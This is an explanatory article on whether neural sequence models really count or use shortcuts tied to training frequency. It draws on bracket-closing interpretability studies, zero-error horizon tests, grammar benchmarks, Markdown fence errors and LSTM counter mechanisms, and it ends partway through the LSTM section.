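# When Neural Networks Only Seem to Count: Shortcut Learning and Training-Set Frequency

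## What counting requires and what a shortcut is

A neural sequence model is a computer program that learns from examples to process ordered items, such as words in a sentence or symbols in code. The best-known kind are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Neural sequence models often get quantities right when those quantities are small or common in their training text. For example, they close two open brackets or correctly report that a list has five entries. But many have failed on larger or rarer quantities that the same rule would cover. Anyone who can count five coins can also count fifty, so such a failure raises the question of whether the model was counting when it got five right. The main alternative explanation is that it used a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the training data but differs from the intended rule on other inputs.

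### Sequence models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which it handles as one unit from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a group of symbols. The items a model is asked to count may therefore differ from its tokens. For example, two consecutive closing brackets can form a single token, and so can a word whose letters someone wants to count.

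Training consists largely of next-token prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the loss on a context x followed by a token y as −log p(y | x, w), where w stands for the weights. This loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. The training loss is the average over all the examples, so an error on a rare input barely changes it.

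A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state, and at each step it combines the state with the new token to produce the next state, using the same weights every time. In principle, this design suits counting well. If one number in the state starts at 0, goes up by 1 at every opening bracket and goes down by 1 at every closing bracket, it always equals the number of brackets still open, however long the text. However, training may not find weights that do this.

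A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no such running state. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two parts to the list: self-attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025, *Benford's Curse*). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Attention takes weighted averages, and an average alone doesn't show how many items went into it, so a transformer has to count less directly. It also has the same number of layers however long the input is, although a model that writes out intermediate steps runs through the layers again for each token it writes.

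### Counting as a procedure

Counting means starting a counter at zero, adding one for each item, and reading the counter at the end. These instructions work for any length because they don't refer to a particular size. The counter is correct at zero, before any items have been counted. If it is correct after k items, adding one makes it correct after k + 1, so it is correct for any number of items. A list of remembered answers lacks this property, since it can be correct for 1 to 20 items and still be wrong for 21.

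A general rule here means a procedure that gives the right answer for every input size that a machine's memory and numerical precision allow. Similarly, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of elementary failures with numbers, holds that a model has properly learned an arithmetic procedure only if it stays correct on inputs longer or larger than any in training. Staying correct on longer inputs is usually called length generalisation.

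Checking whether brackets are balanced requires a slightly more complex form of counting. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a grammar in which a balanced string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a balanced string, the matching closing bracket and another balanced string. Nesting depth is the largest number of brackets open at any point. With one kind of bracket, a single counter is enough. It goes up by one for each `(` and down by one for each `)`, and the string is balanced exactly when the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. With several kinds, a count is not enough, because `([)]` passes that test but is not balanced. The procedure must also keep track of which kind of bracket opened last.

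### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. An overfitting rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut also works on new examples of the same kind, but fails on examples that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works on all of these.

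In their toy demonstration, a three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned positions. Shape or the number of white pixels would have fitted the training images just as well, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data showed which rule was intended.

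Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify bracket strings, using data on which two rules are both perfectly accurate. One rule checks for proper nesting. The other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, so it would accept a string such as `)(`. The equal-count rule is a shortcut because the task was to check nesting, even though a model using it could count flawlessly at any length without relying on memorized answers.

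Shortcuts can also get into a test by accident. The bracket test in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes improperly nested strings made by deleting one bracket from a proper string. A proper string always has an even number of brackets, so a model could identify these strings from their length alone. The designers noticed this and found evidence that the models were not doing so. An available shortcut is therefore a reason to check whether a model uses it, not proof that it does.

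### Memorised examples, local patterns and rules

The common claim that a model "just memorised" the small cases conflates two different things. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a strict definition of memorising a single example. The degree of memorisation is the probability that the model gets the example right when it is in the training set, minus the probability that it does so when the example is left out, with each probability measured over many training runs. If the difference is large, say above 0.5, the model's success depends on having that example in its training set.

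A model might learn from tens of thousands of instances to write two closing brackets after two open ones. Removing any one instance would change nothing, so by Feldman's measure the model has memorised none of them. It has learned a pattern that carries over to new expressions with two open brackets, but the pattern does not cover expressions with seven. A model with the general rule would also close seven brackets correctly, even if its training data stopped at four.

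A model that succeeds on new examples cannot have memorised them, but it may have learned either a local pattern or a rule. Trained networks can also learn something in between. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), small transformers learned to match twenty types of bracket in strings nested up to ten deep. They reached perfect accuracy on new strings like those in training and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than any in training. They succeeded on some cases at depths 11 and 12, so what they had learned extended beyond the training range, but not indefinitely.

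### The skew in natural text

Natural text gives a model many examples of a few quantities and very few of the rest. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, extracted about 1.74 million numbers from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of British English. The number 1 makes up 18.1% of the whole numbers, 2 makes up 10.8% and 3 makes up 5.9%, for a combined share of more than a third.

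Size only partly explains how often a number appears in the corpus, because round numbers are far more common than their neighbours. The number 100 appears 14,819 times, against 881 for 99 and 429 for 101. Even 1,000, with 6,975 appearances, is about eight times as common as 99. Round numbers are one of the few exceptions to the usual link between size and frequency, so they matter for any attempt to explain errors by training frequency.

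Number frequencies on the web follow much the same pattern. In December 2004 Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, used a search engine covering some eight billion pages to find how many pages contained each number. For non-round numbers, the page count fell roughly as n to the power −1.3, so a number ten times larger appeared on about twenty times fewer pages. For powers of ten, up to 100 billion, the exponent was only −0.5, so each extra zero cut the page count by a factor of about three. Shao and colleagues examined a 22.4-terabyte corpus that developers use to train language models and found its digits skewed towards small values, closely matching Benford's law. Under that law, a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9.

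Woodin and Winter, in *Numbers in context*, classified 3,600 numbers by use and found that 83.4% expressed quantities, while the rest gave a rank or served as a label. But a page that mentions 1,000 people does not show 1,000 things to count. Numeral frequencies are therefore good evidence of which answers are common in text, but weaker evidence of how much practice a model gets at counting to those numbers.

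Sentences also become rarer quickly as nesting deepens. According to *Multiple final embedding of clauses*, each further level of clauses added at the end of a sentence in English, Finnish, German and Swedish is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth level. Clauses in the middle of other clauses are harder to read and rarer still. In *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016), a parser that could handle at most two levels of such centre-embedding covered 95% to 99% of sentences in most of the languages studied. However, there is no sharp cutoff in depth. *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) examined large written corpora in 17 languages and found that frequency drops steeply over the first few levels, then declines slowly over many more. A small part of the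 deepest nesting seems to come from garbled text such as broken tables.

Collecting more text of the same kind adds examples of the rarer quantities, which can widen the training range, but their share stays the same, so the skew remains. Geirhos and colleagues argue more broadly that enlarging a dataset does not by itself remove shortcut opportunities. Feldman's analysis adds a reason why a learner might store rare cases individually. In data with a long tail, many kinds of case appear only once, and a learner that ignores them loses accuracy. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 50,000 samples from 50,000 items, about 17% of the samples are of items that appear only once, and failing to fit them lowers accuracy by roughly seven percentage points. That argument applies when the answer to a rare case cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. In counting, a learner that has the rule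 can infer it, but a learner without the rule has to treat each rare quantity as a separate fact.

### A table that passes for a counter

Suppose a hypothetical training set contains a million bracket expressions. Each opens some brackets, with other text in between, and then closes them all, and a model must produce the right number of closing brackets. One model has a counter, while another has a table with entries for only one to four open brackets and gets any expression with more than four wrong.

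We can express the penalty as training loss by treating each expression as one prediction and assuming that the model assigns the right answer a probability of 1 if it has an entry for that expression and 0.01 if it doesn't.

| Depth | Expressions | Share | Average loss if only this entry is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 90% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 90,000 | 9% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 0.9% | 0.041 |
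| 4 | 900 | 0.09% | 0.0041 |
| 5 or more | 100 | 0.01% | 0.00046 |

Each further entry helps a tenth as much as the one before it. The table is wrong on at most 0.01% of the expressions, and replacing it with a true counter would lower the average loss by 0.00046. This is a very small gain, especially for a model that must also predict everything else in its training text.

Ordinary testing will probably miss the difference between the table and the counter. A random test set of 1,000 expressions from the same source has about a 90% chance of containing none deeper than four, in which case both score 100%. A larger test set doesn't help if the testers keep to depths 1 to 4, because only deeper expressions can separate the two.

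Would training really settle for the table? That depends on how much simpler the table is and on how much data there is. Wang and Murfet use a formula from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, which here takes this form:

log odds of counter over table ≈ n × (L_table − L_counter) + (λ_table − λ_counter) × log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of a solution. In the simplest statistical models λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller. When two solutions have equal loss, as the nesting and equal-count rules do, the first term is the same for both, so the simpler solution is preferred.

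With the invented numbers and a million examples, the first term is about 460 and log n is about 13.8, so the formula favours the table only if its λ is lower than the counter's by more than about 33. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, a difference of about one half is enough, because the counter's advantage per example is small but accumulates with more data. The formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and the idea that ordinary training follows the same preference is still a hypothesis. In line with the theory, though, Wang and Murfet found that changing the weight of selected "almost nested" or "almost equal" training strings shifted the proportion of models that learned each rule.

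The tenfold drop from one depth to the next is somewhat steeper than the sevenfold drop for clauses in prose, and much steeper than the drop in computer code. Among 10,406 short Java functions in the evaluation data of *Interpretability Illusions*, 2,817 had a nesting depth above three, counting round, square and curly brackets together. A table that stopped at three would be too shallow for more than a quarter of them, so training on code rewards a model far more for handling depths beyond the first few. Even so, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found bracket errors in language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

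## Closing and checking brackets, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2

In 2020, a player of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, set up a scene in which a teacher explains balanced brackets to a student called John. GPT-3 wrote John's answers, and John never mastered the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the risks of AI, pointed out two possible explanations. GPT-3 might not have learned the rule, or it might have learned it but predicted, as its training rewards, that a struggling student in a story would keep making mistakes. Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could show definitively which explanation was right, and expected nobody to claim the money.

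A model that continues a story about a weak student should write weak answers, so its mistakes there are poor evidence of what it can compute. But in an online discussion of the bounty, several commenters thought the simpler explanation fit the transcript better.

One of them counted John's answers and found 18 right out of 32. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 30% of the time, but a model imitating a clueless student might also score near chance. Two other details are stronger evidence that GPT-3 wasn't consistently portraying a slow student. It had at some point written wrong feedback for the teacher, who was supposed to know the rule, and the player had edited it out. John also got a string wrong after hearing its answer, although GPT-3 had earlier written that he answered every question correctly.

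Another commenter had GPT-3 play mathematicians, a Python interpreter and a calculator with a bracket-checking function. The calculator seemed more reliable at first, but it also wrongly reported that the brackets in `(A-B)^2 = A^2 - B^2` were unbalanced. Keeping John in character can't explain that error, because GPT-3 was now playing a calculator. When the same commenter had GPT-3 write its own examples of balanced strings, it eventually produced an endless run of opening brackets, apparently because each one made another more likely. The commenter concluded that GPT-3 was doing something close to autocomplete.

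Another proposal was a cleaner test that would give GPT-3 the same question after a prompt about a clever person and after a prompt about a dull one, then compare the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer. The probability should be clearly higher for the clever person if the model has learned the rule and is playing a character, and about the same for both if it hasn't learned the rule. Repeating the test with increasingly hard problems would show the limit of the model's ability without anyone having to interpret a story.

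With a different prompt, GPT-3 correctly classified four short strings, `()(())`, `()(()`, `)(` and `()()()`, which the commenter typed with spaces between the brackets. The commenter took this as proof that GPT-3 could learn to balance a small number of brackets, but four strings are too few to show that. Random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen. A much simpler rule, calling a string balanced if it starts with an opening bracket and has an even number of symbols, also classifies all four correctly, though it would wrongly accept `())(`.

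Someone else noticed that GPT-3 could repair the brackets in an expression like `f(f(f(x)))` but did badly with brackets on their own. Tokenisation was a possible cause, since a run of brackets can merge into a single token, but John had tried putting spaces between the brackets, which should prevent merging, and it hadn't helped. The same commenter guessed that the problem was more like GPT-3's difficulty with parity, which means telling whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. In the forum discussion *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, a user who had tried parity with spaced digits reported that GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line and gave 0 and 1 roughly equal probability.

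None of these commenters argued that GPT-3 handled small cases because such cases are common in its training text. The remark about `f(f(f(x)))` comes closest, since brackets often appear in nested function calls, but the commenter did not draw that conclusion.

### Closing one to four brackets

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so outsiders could not examine its internal computations. Rai and colleagues could do so for the seven models they tested: four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and three models with about seven billion parameters each (CodeLlama-7b, Llama2-7b and Pythia-6.9b).

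Each prompt consists of a comment, such as `#print the string 250`, and an unfinished line of code, such as `print(str(str(250`. The model must continue with the right number of closing brackets, which is three in this example and ranges from one to four across the prompts. For each number of brackets, the researchers made 350 prompts for analysing the models, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing, using random numbers between 100 and 999.

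All seven models closed one and two brackets correctly every time, but most did badly with three and four. Every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four brackets, and GPT-2 XL, the largest of them, also scored 0% on three. CodeLlama did far better, averaging 96% across one to four brackets.

The prompts for a given depth differ only in the number, so the test set is more like one question asked 150 times than 150 different questions. A model that gets one of them wrong will tend to get them all wrong, which makes scores of exactly 0% and 100% less surprising than they look.

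To find out where the errors came from, Rai and colleagues scored the models' components separately. They looked at two kinds. An attention head is one of the units that work in parallel inside a self-attention layer, and CodeLlama has 1,024 of them. A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward network, and CodeLlama has 131,072. Each component adds its own list of numbers to the total that the model's final matrix converts into token scores. Passing one component's list through the final matrix on its own therefore gives an estimate of how much that component raises or lowers the score of each token:

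component's scores = component's output × final matrix

The tokenisers of all seven models have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets. For a prompt that needs three, the researchers marked a component as correct if it scored `)))` at least as high as each of the other three runs. A component's accuracy at a depth is the share of prompts at that depth for which it was correct. The table shows how many attention heads reached 70% accuracy at only one depth, at two depths, and so on.

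| Model | Attention heads | One depth | Two depths | Three depths | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Across the seven models, 145 heads were accurate at a single depth and 24 at more than one. The imbalance was greater among neurons, with 4,517 accurate at a single depth and 17 at more than one.

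A head can be accurate at one depth without responding to the prompt. If it always favours `))`, it scores 100% when two brackets are due and 0% otherwise. A second measurement suggests that many components are close to this. The researchers counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token at least half of its highest score for any token in the vocabulary. They then measured how often each component promoted a run of brackets when that run was correct (recall), and how often the run was correct when the component promoted it (precision). Some components had high recall, but none had high precision, so even the helpful ones also raised the scores of wrong answers. The model's prediction is the sum of many such unselective contributions.

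Neurons also have a structural limit. A neuron always adds the same list of token scores, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. A positive coefficient favours the bracket token with the highest score in the list, and a negative one favours the token with the lowest. A neuron can therefore favour at most two of the four runs, however well its coefficient tracks the depth. In CodeLlama, neuron 11 in layer 19 has `)` near the bottom of its list and both `)))` and `))))` near the top. Its coefficient averaged −1.04 when one bracket was due and 1.29 when four were due, so it pushed in the right direction both times, but it could not raise the score of four brackets without also raising the score of three.

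Attention heads don't have this limit because what they add depends on which earlier tokens they attend to. Head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama is the only head in the table that was accurate at all four depths. It was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the full model. It attends mostly to the name of the first function whose bracket is still open, which in these prompts is the function at the start of the line. Head 16 in the same layer, another of CodeLlama's more general heads, attends mainly to the opening bracket. A head that works at only one depth spreads its attention widely, with the largest share on the marker that begins the text.

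The head can't get the number of open brackets directly from the first function name. In these models, a position receives information only from earlier positions, so the position of `print` holds nothing about the brackets that come after it. The count must come from how the head divides its attention or from what it picks up elsewhere in the line. The head gives the right answer at four depths, but Rai and colleagues chose to study only the components that act directly on the final scores, so it remains unknown whether anything before the head counts the brackets.

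### Strengthening the reliable heads

If the models contain components that favour the right answer, errors may occur because less reliable components outweigh them. Rai and colleagues tested this by amplifying the reliable ones. They ranked the components first by the number of depths at which each was accurate, then by how well it promoted right answers without promoting wrong ones. They multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0 and changed nothing else in the model. They amplified the same components by the same amount at every depth, so the intervention gave the model no information about how many brackets were needed.

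Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets, though five heads were enough for three brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. The researchers investigated this exception but could not explain it. Boosting neurons alone had little or no effect, particularly in the smaller models.

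This is good evidence that models that never closed three or four brackets already contained the information needed to do so, because the boost adds no new knowledge. It also did little harm elsewhere. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, boosting 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.48% to 29.87%, Pythia's from 10.36% to 10.97% and Llama2's from 11.58% to 17.07%. Boosting more than 20 heads lowered the scores again.

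No single mechanism seems essential. In Pythia, two non-overlapping sets of four heads each brought accuracy on four brackets to about 100%. GPT-2 XL had no head that was accurate at all four depths, so its recovery must have come from several heads that were each accurate at only some depths. Boosting more heads can also lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% on four brackets, but boosting five more that contribute to the task only at earlier steps reduced it to 4%.

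Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if it is accurate at more than one of the four depths. This is a much weaker standard than requiring a general rule, which would also have to work at depths of five, fifty and five hundred. No prompt needed more than four closing brackets, because longer runs take more than one token and the method scores one token at a time. A lookup table with four entries would therefore have passed every test that the strengthened models passed.

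Each additional open bracket in these prompts also comes with another `str`, so the number of closing brackets due can be inferred from the length of the line. No bracket has closed yet, so the prompts can't distinguish a head that finds the first bracket still open from one that finds the first bracket of any kind. Lines such as `print(str(5) + str(250`, with three brackets opened and two still open, would separate these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the boosting works.

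### Frequency, tokens or something else

Training frequency is a natural explanation for these results, but it is an inference, because Rai and colleagues did not count how often each depth occurs in the models' training text. One and two closing brackets are easy for every model, three and four are hard for most, and in most of the models the number of accurate components shrinks as the depth grows. CodeLlama, which had further training on computer code, averaged 96%. All of this would follow if the models had learned each depth separately and seen fewer examples of the deeper ones, but several other explanations fit the same results.

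The main rival explanation is tokenisation. A person closing four brackets writes one, checks what is left, and writes another. These models have to choose between `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))` in a single step. The four tokens are separate vocabulary entries, and nothing in the entry for `)))` marks it as one bracket longer than `))`, so the model can learn this only from the contexts in which each token appears. In principle, it could also close four brackets by writing `))` twice, but the researchers observed that a model that splits a run this way hardly ever finishes correctly. If this explanation is right, a model might track depth correctly and still pick the wrong token.

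The two explanations overlap, since a token for four brackets will be rare in training text if four brackets rarely close together, but they predict different results. If the single-step choice is the problem, a model that reads and writes every bracket as its own token should close three or four brackets correctly, even if deep nesting is rare in its training data. If frequency is the problem, that model should still fail, and adding more training examples of depths three and four should fix the failure without changing the tokens.

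Another possibility is that the expression is rare, rather than the depth. Applying `str` to a string has no effect, so programmers have little reason to write `str(str(str(250)))`. A model may have seen plenty of code that closes four brackets but almost none that looks like this. GPT-3's success with `f(f(f(x)))` and its trouble with bare brackets also suggest that the text around the brackets matters, although that comparison rests on one commenter's informal tests.

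Interference between components, the explanation in the paper's title, is compatible with all of these. It describes what happens inside the model when it outputs the wrong token. Rare examples, awkward tokens and odd prompts could each explain why training made the unreliable components strong enough to outweigh the reliable ones.

### The zero-error horizon of GPT-5.2

The models in these experiments were small and old by 2026, but GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI model, still made mistakes on very short strings in tests published that January. The tests measure the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. A tester gives the model all the problems of size 1, then all those of size 2, and so on until the first mistake. If the mistake comes at size n, the horizon is n − 1.

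GPT-5.2's horizon for deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced was 10 characters. It failed on an 11-character string of five opening brackets followed by six closing ones. Its horizon for parity was only 4 characters, and it failed on `11000`, which contains two 1s.

The bracket failure is striking because the model could easily have avoided it by counting the opening and closing brackets and comparing the totals, or by noticing that 11 brackets can't balance because 11 is odd. However, a model that can't tell whether a five-digit string has an even number of 1s may not be able to use the second method.

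Average accuracy would have hidden this. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten brackets, and only 64 of them are balanced. A program that always answered "unbalanced" would be right about 97% of the time, yet its horizon would be 1, because it would fail on `()`. Always giving the same answer on parity would be right only half the time, because half the strings at every length have an even number of 1s. Changing any single digit also changes the answer. This may partly explain why the parity horizon is so much shorter.

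The measure is also strict, because a single error sets the horizon. A horizon of 10 does not mean that a model's method stops working at 11. A model with a sound procedure that failed at random on one string in a thousand would get through all 2,046 strings of up to 10 brackets without a mistake only about 13% of the time. GPT-5.2's horizon would be the same whether it failed on most of the 2,048 strings of 11 brackets or on just one. We would need the error rate at each length to distinguish a lookup table that covers only shorter strings from a procedure that sometimes fails.

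Frequency might contribute to this error. Five opening brackets followed by five closing ones form a familiar pattern, and the failing string has just one bracket too many. A model that relied on how typical a string looks would probably call it balanced. Tokenisation is again another possible explanation, because a tokeniser that merges runs of brackets would give the model a few tokens whose lengths it has to know, instead of eleven separate symbols. The horizon alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same tests, multiplication errors were compared with how often each problem appeared in a large text collection, and smaller models depended on frequency more than larger ones did.

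### Longer strings and unfamiliar grammars

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a better chance of carrying out a counting procedure, because they can record the running count as they go. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* followed five of them, versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 2 to 500 symbols. The tasks included checking whether brackets nest properly and finding the parity of a string of 0s and 1s, with 100 random strings for each length. The researchers described a model's chance of a correct answer at length n with the formula

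p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest problems, and p∞ is the level accuracy falls to on very long ones. Accuracy falls from p₀ to p∞ more slowly when the decay scale ν is larger.

A model that had memorised patterns up to some size should give near-perfect answers up to that size and guess beyond it. If a model instead follows a procedure with a small, constant chance of error at each symbol, its accuracy should decline exponentially. If that chance is 1 in 100, the model gets through n symbols without an error with probability 0.99ⁿ, which corresponds to a ν of about 100. So the gradual decline is some evidence that these models carry out a procedure imperfectly. The evidence is weak for small sizes, because the lengths jump from 2 to 10 and then to 50, and a sudden drop between 10 and 50 would be hard to see.

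Decay scales grew with model size, but less than proportionally. On another task, adding up lists of numbers, doubling a model's size raised ν by a factor of about 1.6. Growth was also less than proportional for brackets, although the estimate depended on whether the researchers let p∞ differ between models.

Balanced brackets are the textbook example of a context-free language, a set of strings generated by rules that replace one symbol with others until only final symbols remain. Brackets are so familiar that a model may have learned habits about them from its training text. One way to avoid this problem is to test models on newly invented languages. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) used 200 randomly generated grammars with up to 500 rules of each type. The model had to decide whether a grammar, given in full in the prompt, could produce a string of up to 50 symbols.

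Random guessing gives 50% on this test. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored 70.4% and 59.2%, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%. The other five models scored between 47.9% and 54.1%. Accuracy fell as grammars grew and as strings lengthened, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. On the largest grammars, every model scored at or below chance. The OpenAI models all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so they were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

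The models' written reasoning is more informative than their scores. On small problems, they often correctly tried the possible ways to build the string from the rules. On larger ones, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because it lacked a certain symbol. That symbol did not occur in the grammar, so any string containing it would have been wrong. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models into rule-based work and guesswork. The share of rule-based work peaked at very short strings and then fell quickly.

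The amount of reasoning followed the same course. It grew at first, stopped growing at string lengths between 4 and 12, depending on the model, and then shrank. At its longest, it used only about a tenth of the available tokens. Standard methods for this problem take a number of steps proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. OpenAI does not show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two models the switch to guessing is inferred only from the length of their reasoning.

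Training frequency cannot explain these failures, though it might explain GPT-2's. The grammars are random and new, so the models could not have memorised common cases and missed rare ones. Small problems were easier because they took less work. The unfamiliar format is also an unlikely explanation, because models that did better on this test also tended to do better on ordinary benchmarks of reasoning and instruction following. Training two small open models directly on the task did not improve their accuracy either. A model can therefore succeed on small inputs and fail on large ones even when the small ones were no more common in its training text. The same pattern in bracket matching is not, on its own, evidence that a model memorised small cases.

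### Code fences that close too early

A problem similar to unclosed brackets occurs in Markdown, the formatting language that chatbots use for headings, lists and code blocks. A line of three backticks, called a fence, opens a code block, and another fence closes it. If a chatbot puts a whole Markdown document inside a code block, and the document contains code blocks of its own, the output often breaks, with half of the document appearing outside the outer block.

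In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how often this happens by giving nine models 4,179 prompts, most of which asked for short documents with code examples, and checking content and fences separately. In the main part of the test, 38.0% of the complete outputs had acceptable content but faulty fences. This figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts, since a third of those in the main part set the hardest condition, telling the model to wrap its entire answer in a code block. When the prompt didn't specify whether to wrap the answer, the models wrapped 37% of their answers, and 40% to 55% of all outputs had some fence error, depending on how much code the document had to contain.

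The experiments suggest that this failure arises because opening and closing fences, unlike brackets, can be identical, rather than because the models lose track of depth, as GPT-2 did with four brackets. Under the Markdown rules, a bare fence closes the current block if it uses the same character as the opening fence and is at least as long. A writer who wants fences inside a block must make the outer one longer or build it from tildes instead of backticks. The models rarely did so without help. Switching the outer fence to tildes, with the nesting unchanged, raised the share of outputs with correct fences from 7.2% to 37.0%. Asking for an outer fence of four characters instead of three raised it from 10.3% to 32.4%.

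Comparisons with other formats support the same reading. Lee and Kang found similar errors with Python's triple quotation marks, which also look the same at both ends. The models did well on JSON, a data format that marks nesting with distinct opening and closing brackets. If they were simply losing count of open blocks, they should have done poorly on JSON too.

The errors in the test are of three kinds: fences that never close, outer blocks that end too soon, and fences that happen to pair up correctly although the outer one is too short to be safe. The third kind may look fine in a chat window and cause trouble only when another program reads the text. The nine models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered with their reasoning modes switched off. Some of the errors therefore come from a failure to plan ahead, because a model has to choose the length of the outer fence before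 writing what goes inside.

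## Recurrent networks trained on strings of a's followed by b's

Rai and colleagues could not tell whether rarity caused GPT-2's bracket errors, because they had not counted how often each depth occurs in its training text. Researchers avoid this problem by generating their own training data. They write down a rule, decide how often each length occurs, train a small network on the resulting strings and test it at any length.

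A standard example is the artificial language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings have n a's followed by n b's, such as `ab` and `aaabbb`. It is the simplest form of bracket closing. No model can predict when the a's will stop, but the first b determines the rest of the string, which is n − 1 more b's and then the end. Each letter is its own token, so tokenisation cannot explain why a network ends the string one b early.

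### A counter inside an LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that dates from 1997. Part of its state is a list of numbers called the cell state. At each step, every number c in that list changes as follows:

new c = f × old c + i × g

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its own previous output, using learned weights.

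Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed how this becomes a counter:

1. Start c at 0.
2. Hold both gates fully open, at 1, so that the cell keeps all of its old value and adds all of the candidate.
3. Set g to +1 for each a and −1 for each b.
4. End the string when c returns to 0.

On `aaabbb`, c goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The rest of the network usually receives c only through the squashing function tanh, which gives practically identical outputs for 72 and 73. That does no harm here, because the network only has to distinguish 0 from other values, and tanh(1) is about 0.76.

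Holding the gates at 1 is difficult because a gate's value approaches 1 as its input grows but never reaches it. If the forget gate f is 0.99, an a contributes only 0.37 to the count after 100 further steps. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an exact LSTM by hand, using a gate input of 127. The gate then falls short of 1 by about e⁻¹²⁷, which the computer rounds away.

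Some other recurrent units cannot count without limit at finite precision, meaning with numbers that have a fixed number of digits, as on any real computer. The simple Elman network applies tanh to its whole state at every step, so the state never leaves the range from −1 to 1. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, uses a single gate z both to keep old information and to add new information:

new h = z × old h + (1 − z) × candidate

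The unit's new value is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range too. The unit keeps all of its old value only when z = 1, and then it adds nothing. Such a network can still count in small steps, say 0.01 for each a, but starting from 0 it reaches the upper limit of 1 after 100 a's. Training can make the steps small enough for the string lengths in the data, but counting longer strings would then require values outside the range.

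A network with ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive ones unchanged, has no such ceiling and can count, although it is hard to train. Even an LSTM that counts exactly fails eventually, because adding 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has no effect beyond about 16.8 million, and trained networks fail far sooner. Transformers have different limits because they keep no running state.

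### Where trained networks go wrong

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM remained correct up to n = 256. For larger n, it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted strings with one b too many.

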